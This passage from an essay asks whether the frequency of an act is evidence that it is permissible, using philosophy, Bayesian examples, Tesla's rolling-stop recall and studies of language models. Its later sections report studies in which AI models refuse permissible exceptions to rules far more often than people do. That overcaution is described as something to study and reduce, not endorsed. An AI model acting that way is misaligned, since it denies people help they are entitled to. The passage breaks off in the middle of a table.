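The model reported the average accurately every time, so it had not misjudged the numbers. But the numbers it picked shifted toward those with better grades, and the shift was much larger when fewer hours earned better grades. There was no significant shift when the researchers removed the grades or assigned them at random. Explicitly telling the model to avoid the bias did not remove it.

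Sivaprasad and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about 500 real quantities, using questions like Bear and Knobe's. In 444 cases the model gave usable answers in which the average and the ideal differed, and in 304 of these its sampled answer fell on the ideal side of the average. They also compared five base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned versions trained further on instructions or human approval. Four of the five base models leaned toward the ideal by a statistically significant margin, and every aligned version did so more often than its base model. Pretraining on text seems to produce some of the shift, and later training seems to add to it. The researchers say the exact origin remains unclear.

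It is also unclear how far these answers are samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when aligned models should have chosen evenly among several options, they gave the same option in more than 94 percent of attempts. Such a model may settle on one answer that seems suitable. The control versions of the glubbing test don't rule this out, because a model that answered 45 every time would also show no shift from the mean. Repeating one answer would not by itself explain why the answers followed the grades, but a model told to pick a number from a graded list might have misread this as a request for a good number.

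On the project page for *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers advise users to treat raw samples as "opinions with a moral tilt". The word "moral" goes beyond the evidence, because the grades for glubbing had no moral content and a model that shifts toward high grades may have no information about which acts are wrong. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

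The shift can still matter in practice. When the researchers had GPT-4 act as a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, 26 of its answers fell on the ideal side of its own average, which usually meant a shorter recovery. A hospital that planned its beds from such answers would have too few. If a researcher had a language model write the 100 pharmacy stories, common faults could be missing both because people left them out of the text the model learned from and because the model's answers shift toward an ideal.

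## When frequency is evidence that an act is permissible

Even a perfectly accurate record of what people do at a pharmacy would not settle what they are permitted to do there. Someone who draws a moral conclusion from the record could mean that an act is permissible because it is common, or that its being common is evidence that it is permissible, just as wet streets are evidence of rain without causing it. These claims need separate arguments, because frequency could be useful evidence even if it never made anything permissible.

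### Does being common make an act permissible?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then slip into statements about what ought to be. He argued that an "ought" expresses something new, so the writer should give a reason why it follows. Philosophers disagree about whether Hume thought nobody could give such a reason or only that nobody had.

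Even on the weaker reading, "92 of 100 customers wait in line" implies nothing about whether waiting is permissible without another premise, such as "whatever most people do is permissible". Adding that premise makes the argument valid, but the premise is a moral claim, and counting more customers won't support it.

Hume also gives reasons to reject that premise. In a footnote about ingratitude, he asks whether an exception to a general rule is always criminal "for no other reason than because it is an exception". Elsewhere he points out that heroic virtue is as unusual as brutal barbarity, so being unusual can't be what makes something a vice. The pharmacy stories illustrate his point, since the kindness and the push are equally rare.

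Hume's own theory connects morality with approval instead. He writes that someone who examines a murder finds only motives, thoughts and other facts, and discovers the vice only by noticing a feeling of disapproval toward the act. But he counts such a feeling as moral only when people consider a character in general, "without reference to our particular interest". The regular customers who approve of serving foreigners last get their medicine sooner, so their approval may not pass this test. Even under a theory that bases morality on approval, a survey of what people approve of doesn't always show what is moral.

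Counting how often people do something also doesn't show whether they treat it as a standard, which is part of how Hart distinguishes rules from habits. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) illustrates the distinction with crossing the street. Most people walk across instead of skipping, and most people cross at a crosswalk. Someone who skips across is merely unusual, but someone who crosses elsewhere may also be criticized, because people treat the crosswalk as a standard. On Hart's theory, a social rule exists when enough people regularly act in a certain way and enough of them use that pattern to judge each other's behavior.

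Criticism can mean several things, though. The philosopher G. J. Warnock objected to Hart's theory with an example from cricket, which later writers adapted to baseball. Fielders usually come closer when a weak batter is up, and people criticize those who don't, but no rule seems to require it. Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green reply that there is a rule, but not one of the rules of baseball. Either way, people who criticize the fielder think he played badly, not that he wronged anyone. Kaplan adds that people can treat a pattern as a standard without thinking it has any moral force, as when diners insist on passing the port to the left. A social rule in Hart's sense therefore involves an attitude as well as a common behavior, but it doesn't settle what is morally permissible.

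The American philosopher Robert Brandom raises a different problem. He uses "regularism" for the view that an act is correct if it fits a regular pattern of behavior, and he objects that any finite stretch of behavior fits infinitely many patterns (Kiesselbach 2012, *Constructing Commitment*). Suppose that of the eight pharmacy customers who don't wait in line, seven find the place empty and one pushes in. The pattern "wait if there is a line" fits 99 customers, and the one who pushed in is an exception. But if he was the only one wearing a red scarf, the pattern "wait if there is a line, unless you are wearing a red scarf" fits all 100, and by that standard nobody has acted incorrectly.

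A statistical learner would prefer the simpler pattern, which is a sensible way to predict what the next customer will do. But a pattern's simplicity is not a moral reason to follow it. If every customer in a town double-parked, the simplest pattern would have no exceptions, and the drivers they blocked in would still have reason to complain.

Brandom traces norms to the way people treat each other's behavior as correct or incorrect, at first by rewarding and punishing it. This raises the same question, because a record of punishments is also finite and people can punish the wrong person. He answers that anyone who describes a practice already makes judgments from inside one. Critics consider this answer circular. Kiesselbach defends him by arguing that people continually adjust their reactions to one another's, and that a theorist's judgments are part of this process. Neither side thinks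 regular behavior alone makes an act correct.

### Where common practice does matter

Conventions are the best example of frequency being evidence that an act is permissible. Where nearly everyone drives on the left, driving on the left is permissible and driving on the right is usually wrong. If nearly everyone drove on the right, the reverse would be true. Hart accepted that practice matters in such cases. *In Defense of the Practice Theory* quotes a passage in which he describes the "general conformity of a group" to a conventional rule as part of each member's reason for accepting it.

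This is consistent with Hume's argument, because the example depends on the moral premise that people should not needlessly endanger each other. How others drive determines which side is dangerous, and past frequency matters only as evidence of what they will do next. If a country announces that everyone will switch sides at midnight, a driver who goes by the past ten years will be on the dangerous side after midnight.

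We can test how far the reply applies by imagining that everyone followed the opposite practice. A customer who lines up on the left of the counter would do just as well on the right if everyone else lined up there. But double-parking would still trap drivers if every customer did it, and it would do more harm than occasional double-parking does, so convention does not justify what the 30 customers who double-park are doing.

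Sometimes a common practice changes how an act affects other people. Suppose that in a neighboring town, drivers who double-park leave the handbrake off so that anyone they block can push the car aside. If everyone there can easily move the cars and nobody minds doing so, double-parking may be permissible, and a visitor who double-parks with the handbrake on does wrong.

Conventions also let people settle on one of several options that were already acceptable. Driving on either side of the road is fine, provided that everyone uses the same side. Serving foreigners last might also keep a busy pharmacy orderly, but they are entitled to their turn no matter how many people ignore that. Departing from a convention can be harmless, as when a customer stands on the wrong side of the counter in an empty pharmacy and takes nobody's place.

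### Is being common a sign that an act is permissible?

Frequency might still be good evidence outside these cases. The argument runs as follows:

- People mostly act permissibly.
- The stories reflect what people do.
- So an act that is common in the stories is probably permissible.

The premise that people mostly act permissibly is plausible for errands, where most of what people do is harmless, but false for bank robbery, where common acts include pointing a gun at the teller. A learner therefore has to know what sort of activity it is studying before it can rely on the premise, and that knowledge is already partly moral.

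Even for errands, the premise that most individual acts are permissible doesn't establish that a common kind of act is permissible. Suppose 100 stories describe ten acts each, and 95 percent of these 1,000 acts are permissible. The other 50 could all be double-parking, one per story, so double-parking would appear in half the stories.

The premise that stories reflect what people do is also doubtful. Writers leave out steps that seem obvious, and they may leave out common faults because these don't seem normal. These omissions don't always weaken the argument (see the numbers below).

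### A calculation with invented numbers

Consider 1,000 kinds of act that people could perform on errands. Suppose that 900 are permissible and 100 are not, and that 30 percent of the permissible kinds and 5 percent of the impermissible kinds are common. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, then yields:

P(permissible | common) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.275 ≈ 0.98

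Learning that an act is common raises the probability that it is permissible from 0.90 to 0.98. Learning that it is rare lowers the probability only to 0.87. Most rare acts are permissible because there are many harmless things that few people happen to do.

Now suppose that 40 percent of the impermissible kinds are common, because they are tempting and nobody punishes them. The table shows both cases.

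| How many impermissible kinds are common | Frequency of the act | Permissible kinds | Impermissible kinds | Probability of being permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Common | 270 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 5% | Rare | 630 | 95 | 0.87 |
| 40% | Common | 270 | 40 | 0.87 |
| 40% | Rare | 630 | 60 | 0.91 |

When 40 percent of the wrong acts are common, a common act is slightly less likely to be permissible than a rare one, so being common is weak evidence that an act is wrong. A common act is still probably permissible, but only because 90 percent of all the acts are.

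The general condition is easiest to see in terms of odds, which here are the probability that an act is permissible divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after learning that the act is common = odds before × *L*

*L* = P(common | permissible) / P(common | impermissible)

*L* is a likelihood ratio, the probability that a permissible act is common divided by the probability that a wrong act is common. An act's being common is evidence that it is permissible when *L* is greater than 1, evidence against it when *L* is less than 1, and no evidence either way when *L* is 1. The odds that the act is permissible start at 9 to 1. If 5 percent of wrong acts are common, *L* is 6 and the odds rise to 54 to 1. If 40 percent are common, *L* is 0.75 and the odds fall to 6.75 to 1.

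Rarity is weak evidence of wrongdoing across a wide range of assumed frequencies. If every impermissible kind of act were rare and 30 percent of permissible kinds were common, a rare act would still be permissible with a probability of 0.86. A rare act would be more likely wrong than not only if more than 800 of the 900 permissible kinds were common. In the case where 5 percent of wrongs are common, a learner that treated every common act as permissible and every rare act as impermissible would be right about only 365 of the 1,000 kinds. A learner that called everything permissible without reading any stories would be right about 900, but it would never detect a wrong.

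Collecting more stories would give a more precise frequency for double-parking, but it would not be enough to estimate *L*, which depends on how often permissible and impermissible acts become common. To estimate *L*, researchers would first have to sort a sample of acts into permissible and impermissible, using moral judgments that don't come from the frequencies.

A learner may also know more about an act than how common it is. Double-parking traps another driver, and most acts that trap someone are wrong. Suppose only 20 percent of them are permissible. With an *L* of 6, learning that double-parking is common raises the probability that it is permissible to 0.60, and with an *L* of 0.75 it lowers it to 0.16. So the conclusion depends on what the learner assumes about temptation and punishment. Frequency should matter less the more the learner knows about the harm and any excuse for it.

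Unfaithful stories can improve the inference. Suppose again that 40 percent of the impermissible kinds are common in life, but writers leave out so many faults that only 10 percent are common in the stories. If the writers report permissible acts accurately, *L* rises from 0.75 to 3, and an act that is common in the stories is permissible with a probability of 0.96. The inference improves because writers leave out acts they disapprove of, so it does not improve for impermissible acts that they see nothing wrong with.

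What people think about an act may be better evidence of whether it is permissible than how often they do it, since they often do things they believe are wrong. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that consensus in people's judgments about a moral claim can be evidence that the claim is universally true, and their experiments indicate that people use it that way. If all 100 pharmacy customers, including the 30 who double-park, said that trapping a driver is wrong, that would be evidence against double-parking. The evidence is weaker if they all learned the opinion from the same source or benefit from holding it.

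### Learning a rule from what is missing

Scripts also leave out many acts, and a learner might infer that an absent act is forbidden. Research on how people learn rules suggests when this inference is reasonable.

Suppose a learner has seen a pharmacist rebuke three customers, all for getting ahead of someone in line. The rule might be narrow ("don't push in") or broad ("don't do anything that makes others wait longer"). Say the narrow rule covers two kinds of act, pushing to the counter and slipping in beside a friend. The broad rule covers eight, including asking long questions and paying in small coins. If the rebukes are a random sample of breaches and each kind is equally likely, the probability of seeing three that fit the narrow rule is:

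narrow rule: (2/2)³ = 1

broad rule: (2/8)³ = 1/64

The evidence therefore favors the narrow rule by 64 to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle: when two rules both fit the examples, the one that covers fewer cases gains more support, and its advantage grows with each example. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that this principle could explain how children learn moral rules that are narrower than utilitarian ones, which judge acts by their consequences, even when the evidence is sparse and ambiguous.

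A learner can use the same reasoning to work out whom a rule covers. Someone who has often seen pharmacists walk behind the counter without complaint, and customers rebuked for doing so, can infer that the rule applies only to customers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied rules that apply to some groups and not others, including in an experiment with 480 adults. They conclude that people can learn such rules by ordinary statistical inference from the evidence, without the tribal bias sometimes offered as an explanation. This bias is a tendency to assume that a group's habits are binding on its members.

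In the pharmacy example, the missing rebukes are informative because the sample consists of breaches. If asking long questions were against the rule, some rebukes for it should have turned up. The 100 pharmacy stories, however, are a sample of behavior. Applying the size principle to them would reveal the limits of what customers usually do, but not the limits of what they are permitted to do, because the stories were not sampled from the set of permitted acts.

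People may also assume that whatever is not expressly prohibited is permitted, and Nichols's *Rational rules* offers a statistical account of how they come to believe this. The assumption suits a list of prohibitions. If a pharmacy's sign bans smoking and dogs, a customer can reasonably conclude that looking at a phone is allowed. The opposite assumption suits a list of permissions, such as a sign naming the only people who may enter the storeroom. Neither assumption suits a script, because a script is neither kind of list.

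### Sentences that nobody says

Children learning a language face a similar problem. They hear "she gave the library the books" and "she donated the books to the library", and eventually learn that "she donated the library the books" is ungrammatical, though adults rarely correct such mistakes systematically. According to a theory called statistical preemption, children infer this because speakers keep saying "donated the books to the library" where "donated the library the books" would have served equally well. A competing theory, entrenchment, holds that frequent use of a verb in any established form counts against new ones.

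In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the two theories with 14 base language models. They compared 20 verbs that have a clear rival form with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. For each verb, they measured how much less probable an unusual sentence was than a conventional one. In one model, LLaMA-2 7B, the difference was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a rival and 0.91 for the others. Across 80 verbs, this model's differences correlated closely with human judgments (0.79). These results suggest that an unused form counts as wrong mainly when another form appears where the unused one was expected.

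The researchers then trained the smallest GPT-2 model further on altered text. Tripling how often the conventional form of ten verbs appeared widened the gap between the two forms by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unusual form narrowed it by 0.29 bits. They took this difference as support for preemption, but conceded that the model's original training, which already favored the conventional forms, might explain some of the difference.

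Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, criticize this measure because the gap can widen when the conventional sentence becomes more probable, even if the unusual one does not become less probable. They trained models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, and measured only the probability of unusual sentences such as "Tommy laughed Mary".

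For each of six verbs, researchers made two versions of the training text. They removed every sentence like "Tommy made Mary laugh" from one version and the same number of other sentences with that verb from the other. If the rival form counts against "Tommy laughed Mary", removing the rival form should make "Tommy laughed Mary" more probable. For most of the verbs, sentences of this kind became less probable. Removing the rival form for all verbs at once had a weak effect in the predicted direction. The models seem to have treated the two forms mostly as similar, so evidence for one also supported the other.

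English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", and earlier experiments showed that they extend this avoidance to invented adjectives of the same type. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) found that even the largest language models they tested did not extend it to invented words such as "asneld". Bonial and colleagues suggest that this is because text records the combinations people produced but not the ones they avoided.

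It is therefore unclear how much language models use preemption. Preemption can be sound reasoning whether or not they use it, but a learner needs to know when a speaker could have used the missing form, as well as how often each form occurs. Wang and colleagues admit that they could not detect this and assumed that the missing form was possible every time a speaker used the rival form.

### Opportunity and cost at the pharmacy

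No customer in the 100 stories walks behind the counter to fetch the medicine, and none recites poetry. Suppose 5 percent of customers would fetch their own medicine if they felt free to, and 0.5 percent would if they didn't. The probability that nobody does it in 100 visits is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the first case and 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, in the second. The absence is about 100 times as likely if something holds customers back. Customers also wait for the pharmacist to bring the medicine instead, even though this takes longer.

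Hardly anyone wants to recite poetry in a pharmacy. Assume that one customer in 1,000 would do it if it were permitted, and one in 10,000 if it were not. The probability that none of 100 customers does it is then about 0.90 if it is permitted and 0.99 if it is not. Seeing nobody recite poetry is almost equally likely in both cases, and customers don't do anything else in its place.

Opportunity also matters for the customer who lets a person in pain go ahead. If only one story includes a person in pain farther back in the line, the customer ahead gave up the place at the only opportunity. If 40 stories do, 39 customers kept their places. The frequency is 0.01 in both cases, so a learner would need to divide by the number of opportunities, but short stories often don't mention who else was there.

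Even with that information, the comparison with language can mislead. When 39 customers keep their places though they could have given them up, a learner that used preemption would infer that giving up a place is wrong. If a speaker consistently chooses one of two sentences that mean the same thing and take the same effort, that choice suggests a convention. But customers have another reason to keep their places, because giving them up would mean waiting longer.

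What an act costs or gains the person who does it helps to explain when its frequency is informative:

| | Benefits the person who does it | Costs the person who does it |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Double-parking: weak evidence that it is permissible | Paying: evidence that something requires it |
| **Rare** | Pushing in: evidence that something discourages it | Letting a person in pain go ahead: weak evidence that it is wrong |

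Convenience explains why people double-park, whether or not it is permissible, and the longer wait explains why few give up their places in line. Customers would rather keep their money, however, so if 97 percent pay, something probably makes them. Anyone in a line would save time by pushing in, so if only one customer does it, something probably holds the others back. Pushing in and giving up a place each appear in only one story, but the rarity of pushing in is much better evidence of what is permissible, because self-interest doesn't explain it.

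That "something" could be conscience, a law or fear of the other customers. Suppose foreigners in the small-town pharmacy never step forward when their turn comes, although doing so would save them an hour. Their holding back is strong evidence that people there would object, even though objecting would be wrong.

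## Common wrongs and rare permissible acts

A learner that accepts whatever is common and rejects whatever is rare will accept common wrongs and reject rare permissible acts. At the invented pharmacy, it accepts double-parking and rejects giving up a place in line to a person in pain. Someone who knows what makes wrongs common and what keeps permissible acts rare can often predict where frequency will be a poor guide to what is permissible.

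### Why wrongs become common

People do wrong more often when they face few consequences. A customer who double-parks saves herself a walk, and the driver she has blocked in, who has the most reason to stop her, hasn't come back yet. Wrongs are also more common when each person harmed loses little. When a customer who has already paid stays at the counter for a minute to finish a phone call, each of the ten people behind her loses a minute, which is hardly worth a quarrel. But if 30 customers a day do the same, the people in line lose a total of five hours.

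Weak enforcement further lowers the risk of breaking a rule. In the *Driver Behavior Study*, the cyclists' campaign group Bicycle Colorado and a traffic camera company blame weak enforcement for much of the bad driving in Colorado, where violations filed under the state's main traffic penalty law fell by 54 percent between 2018 and 2024. Both organizations want more automated enforcement, so they are not neutral. They also describe an "everyone does it" attitude to using phones at the wheel. Of the drivers their cameras could see clearly, 3.8 percent were distracted, but at one intersection the figure was 33 percent, so a wrong that is rare across a state can still be common on a particular street.

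People may also do wrong because each thinks the others approve. The customers who double-park could all privately dislike the practice and misjudge one another, as the American students did about drinking. Or they may know that others disapprove but see no point in holding back alone, like the applicants who pay bribes.

These conditions make wrong acts common without making them any less wrong. They make harmless acts common too, so a learner can't use them to tell which acts are wrong.

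### Why permissible acts stay rare

Many permissible acts are rare because hardly anyone wants to do them, such as paying for medicine in small coins. A learner does little harm by avoiding these, but it does more harm when it rejects acts that are rare because few people need them or because people need them only occasionally.

A blind customer may ask the pharmacist to read the instructions aloud at every visit. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl's program requires at least four sentences to form an event. If one customer in 200 is blind, the chance that 100 randomly chosen customers include at least four blind people is about 0.2 percent. The finished script would almost certainly omit the request, even if every blind customer makes it. Other needs can arise for anyone but seldom do, as when a customer with diabetes urgently needs sugar and can't wait in line for it.

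Some permissible acts are rare because they require a person to give something up, like a place in line, and others because nobody has thought of them. Suppose a customer at a crowded pharmacy suggests that everyone write a number on a slip of paper and sit down until it comes up. Nobody has done this there before, but a year later every customer may be doing it. A learner that avoided everything absent from its stories could never have suggested the idea, though it could join in once the practice appeared in them.

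### Tesla's rolling stop

The law generally requires drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, but many don't. When researchers watched drivers in Quebec between 1979 and 1985, 59 to 78 percent stopped completely when other traffic was crossing, but only 12 to 33 percent did when there was none. In Colorado, according to Bicycle Colorado, nearly half the drivers treated stop signs as yield signs, slowing down and continuing if the way looked clear. The group chose places where residents had raised safety concerns, so the share across the state may be lower.

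In October 2020, the carmaker Tesla built this habit into its software by adding a "rolling stop" to Full Self-Driving (Beta), a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour, but only if the owner had switched the feature on and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. The car also had to have sufficient visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition wasn't met, it stopped completely.

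Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the feature in all 53,822 cars that had the software. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted there had been "no safety issues". But in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla called the feature a safety defect, although the software had done what its engineers intended.

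#### Illegal and immoral

Being illegal doesn't by itself make a rolling stop at a stop sign wrong. In some places the law lets cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs, and an Oregon State University study described by Hammon (2024) in *Research* found that these laws don't lead cyclists or motorists to behave unsafely. If one cyclist rolls through an empty intersection where this is legal, and another does the same across the border where it isn't, it would be strange to say that only the second had wronged somebody.

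When a rolling stop is wrong, it is usually because it endangers other people. A driver who crosses at 2 miles an hour and can see that the intersection is empty endangers almost nobody. But drivers misjudge whether an intersection is empty, and may overlook someone on foot or on a bicycle. A pedestrian may also step off the curb, reasonably expecting the driver to stop because the sign requires it, and a driver who rolls through lets that pedestrian down.

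There is little evidence about how dangerous rolling stops are. The Colorado State Patrol attended 401 crashes in 2024 in which drivers had disobeyed red lights or stop signs, with 85 people injured and three killed, but Bicycle Colorado does not separate rolling stops from other violations. Researchers at Iowa State University identified 38 crashes, near-crashes and similar events at rural intersections, and found that drivers in them were less likely to have stopped. But ignoring a sign altogether is more dangerous than creeping past it, so this is weak evidence about Tesla's feature.

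Even a tiny risk adds up across a fleet. Suppose each rolling stop has a one in ten million chance of injuring someone. A driver who makes five a day has about one chance in 5,500 of injuring someone in a year, and could drive for a lifetime without seeing the habit cause any harm. If all 53,822 cars did the same, they would injure about ten people a year. A company that chooses for the whole fleet therefore can't excuse itself, as an individual driver can, by saying that its contribution is negligible.

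Some rolling stops are common wrongs, while others are common but only illegal. Counting rolling stops doesn't distinguish the two, because "nearly half the drivers" includes both drivers who checked an open intersection and drivers who were looking at a phone. Tesla tried to allow only the harmless ones by setting conditions. Whether the conditions worked depends on how reliably the cars detected people, which is not covered in the recall report.

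#### Is it safer to drive like everyone else?

People sometimes defend such habits by arguing that matching the surrounding traffic is safer. On a road where everyone else slightly exceeds the speed limit, a car that keeps to it forces others to brake or overtake. At a stop sign, a driver who expects the car ahead to roll through may hit it if it stops. Which behavior is dangerous depends partly on what others do, as with driving on the left or right.

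This argument is good where it applies, but it doesn't apply well to Tesla's feature. Rolling through can help avoid a rear-end collision only if somebody is following closely, and the feature required that no relevant cars be moving near the intersection. If "relevant" included cars behind, there was no driver close behind for a full stop to surprise. If it didn't, braking early and gently would have protected the driver behind without adding to the danger for a pedestrian in front.

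Tesla has since made a more general case for driving as people do. In *Article 39*, a document about regulatory approval, the company describes its system as a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", and objects that rules written for conventional software prevent the system from taking "intuitive and safe actions". Tesla wants to sell the system, so independent crash data would be more persuasive than its own account.

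#### From a written rule to an imitated habit

Disabling the rolling stop did not end the problem. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same system, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop among the faults. Later that year Musk demonstrated version 12, which learned from videos of people driving. According to InsideEVs, he said the system had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign. EVANNEX's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Test Drives FSD v12 in Livestream* reports that during the demonstration the car failed to stop completely at a stop sign painted on the road. The system could easily have learned this habit from its examples, but one incident doesn't show that it did. Teslarati, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, adds that US officials were studying whether to let self-driving cars copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs.

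Engineers had written the 2020 feature as a list of conditions, which regulators could read and Tesla could delete. A system trained by imitation has no such list, so Tesla would have to change the training examples or add some other control to change its behavior at stop signs. Tesla says it imitates high-quality driving, so somebody has to decide whether a careful rolling stop counts as high quality, however many drivers do it.

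In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Tesla about 62 complaints and other reports that its cars had committed traffic violations. The violations NHTSA lists involve red lights, wrong-way driving and misuse of lanes, but not rolling stops. The cars may have been stopping properly by then, but drivers who roll through stop signs themselves are unlikely to complain when their cars do it, so complaints are a poor way to detect a common wrong.

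### Going ahead in a line

Almost everyone knows that people in a line should take turns in order, and almost everyone accepts exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied which exceptions people accept. They wrote 25 short scenarios about lines at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom. For example, one customer wants to replace a spoon he dropped and another wants a second soda, while one traveler's flight leaves in 20 minutes and another's in three hours. They analyzed answers from 301 online participants, who judged whether each person could go ahead without waiting.

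Acceptance of requests to skip the line varied by degrees, which neither of two rules would predict. If people had applied the rule "don't cut in line", they would have rejected every request. The researchers also considered a more flexible rule that lets people skip the line unless they want the main thing others are waiting for, such as a sandwich at a deli. That rule would allow the request for a spoon and forbid the one for a soda, but it would divide requests sharply into acceptable and unacceptable. It also wouldn't explain why some people who wanted the main service, like the traveler about to miss a flight, had a better case than others.

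Participants also estimated how each act would affect the person cutting, the people waiting and the line as a whole, how likely the situation was to arise on a given day, and how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line. The last estimate had the strongest correlation with whether participants accepted the act. This correlation doesn't establish cause, because participants who already thought an act was fine may have been inclined to say that nothing bad would follow if everyone did it. But the order of the questions made no detectable difference, so making the estimates first doesn't seem to have changed participants' judgments.

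Asking what would happen if everyone did it helps explain why a permissible act can be rare. If everyone with a diabetic emergency went straight to the counter, the other customers would lose a minute every few months, but if everyone who wanted a sandwich did so, there would be no line. The exception is acceptable partly because the need is rare, so a learner that treats rarity as a sign of wrongdoing has the relationship backwards.

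Awad and colleagues say they studied what people think is right, not what is right. Their participants judged cutting without asking, which is harder to justify than accepting a place that someone offers. At the invented pharmacy, the customer agreed to let the person in pain go ahead. Anyone between them in the line would have waited longer only if the customer let her in without taking her old place.

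### When a rule is good enough

A person can't stop to consider every exception each time she joins a line. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that those affected would agree to. Working out those terms takes effort, so they propose that an agent should often rely on a rule and save careful thought for cases where it is worth the cost. In one version of the proposal, the agent chooses a method *m*, such as following a rule or imagining a negotiation, to maximize the expected value of

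Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*(*m*)

Each Δ*u* is what one affected person gains compared with a situation where nobody cooperates, and *C* is the cost of using the method.

If two customers at the pharmacy each gain 5 from keeping their order instead of scrambling at the counter, the product of their gains is 25. Swapping places would give gains of 4 and 6, for a product of 24, so they should keep their order. But if the customer behind is in pain and waiting reduces her gain to 2, keeping the order yields only 10, while swapping still yields 24. If thinking the case through subtracts 3 from the product, it is worth doing when she is in pain (24 − 3 = 21, against 10 for keeping the order without thinking) but not otherwise (25 − 3 = 22, against 25).

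An agent that can't tell in advance which case it faces has to pick one method for both. With these numbers, following the rule every time is better on average unless more than about a fifth of the cases involve pain. If only one in 100 does, the agent follows the rule and the person in pain always waits. An easily noticed clue, such as a customer doubled over in her chair, would let the agent think only when it matters. On this account, an agent can legitimately use frequency to decide when a rule is good enough, but frequency doesn't determine what the agent should do once it notices the exception.

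The formula is only one way to express the idea. Because it subtracts a loss from a product of gains, measuring them in different units could reverse the decision.

### Language models and justified exceptions

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) turned studies of this kind into a test for language models. The test has 148 cases about cutting in line, interfering with a neighbor's property, and jumping noisily into a pool at a summer camp that forbids it. The researchers invented the camp's rule so that participants would have to reason about its purpose. In one case, the rule exists to protect an art class from noise, and a child wants to jump in because a bee is attacking her. About 70 percent of participants said this was acceptable.

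People agreed more about some cases of cutting in line. Of 86 people, 88 percent would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, and 5 percent would let a traveler with three hours to spare skip ahead. A model passes a case if it predicts whether people tended to accept the exception, so the test's "permissible" label reflects what a group of US residents judged permissible.

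The table shows some of the results as percentages. F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives a particular answer with the share of cases it finds where that answer is correct, averaged over "permissible" and "not permissible". The last column is the share of a model's mistakes in which it answered "not permissible" about something people accepted.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | F1 on lines | Mistakes that were too strict |
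|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 61 | 46 | 33 | 100 |
| Delphi | 61 | 49 | 33 | 98 |
| InstructGPT | 64 | 54 | 42 | 99 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 66 | 64 | 62 | 67 |

Delphi had trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, yet on the line-cutting cases it scored the same as a program that always answers "no". Those judgments evidently did not teach it when an exception applies. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, was nearly as strict. When the researchers asked it to explain its answers, 79 percent of its explanations quoted the rule and left out what was new about the case.

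In MoralCoT, Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT a series of questions about the purpose of the rule and who would gain or lose if someone broke it, then asked for a verdict. This improved its score on the line-cutting cases by about 20 points. Its overall accuracy was still only five points higher than it would have been if it had always answered "no", and scores varied with the wording of the questions.

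These models are now several generations old, and newer ones have had mixed results on other tests of the same ability. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 303 people with 13 models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1. Each person and model played a role with a policy to follow, such as a clerk who may accept returns only of shirts in their original condition. When the shirt had arrived torn, 73 percent of the people accepted the return, while the models usually refused. In another scenario, a friend had set a $10 limit for flour, and 92 percent of people would pay a cent more. The study varied how far each request departed from the policy, across 60 versions in all. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in every version, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48.

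Asking models to reason as consequentialists or as virtuous people barely helped, because they used each theory to justify obeying the policy. Further training on people's decisions and explanations worked much better, and the improvement carried over to new situations. Some caution in a model may still be appropriate. A person who sets a spending limit for software might want it to ask before exceeding that limit, even by a cent, but the people in the study had to imagine being the clerk or the friend.

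Other research suggests that models can recognize a rule's purpose. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), models' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule depended on both its wording and its purpose, as people's do, although in some cases models gave more weight to the wording than the researchers expected. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested professional exceptions whose conditions are documented. Models failed to apply a valid exception in 3.5 percent of the relevant responses and applied one without justification in 1.3 percent, so both errors were infrequent, but models were more often too strict. Recognizing an undocumented exception is harder than applying a documented one, however.

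### Rare acts that are required

Separating duties from options among the permissible acts reveals a more serious mistake than missing a kindness.

| | Required | Permissible but not required | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Pays | Looks at a phone | Double-parks and blocks a driver |
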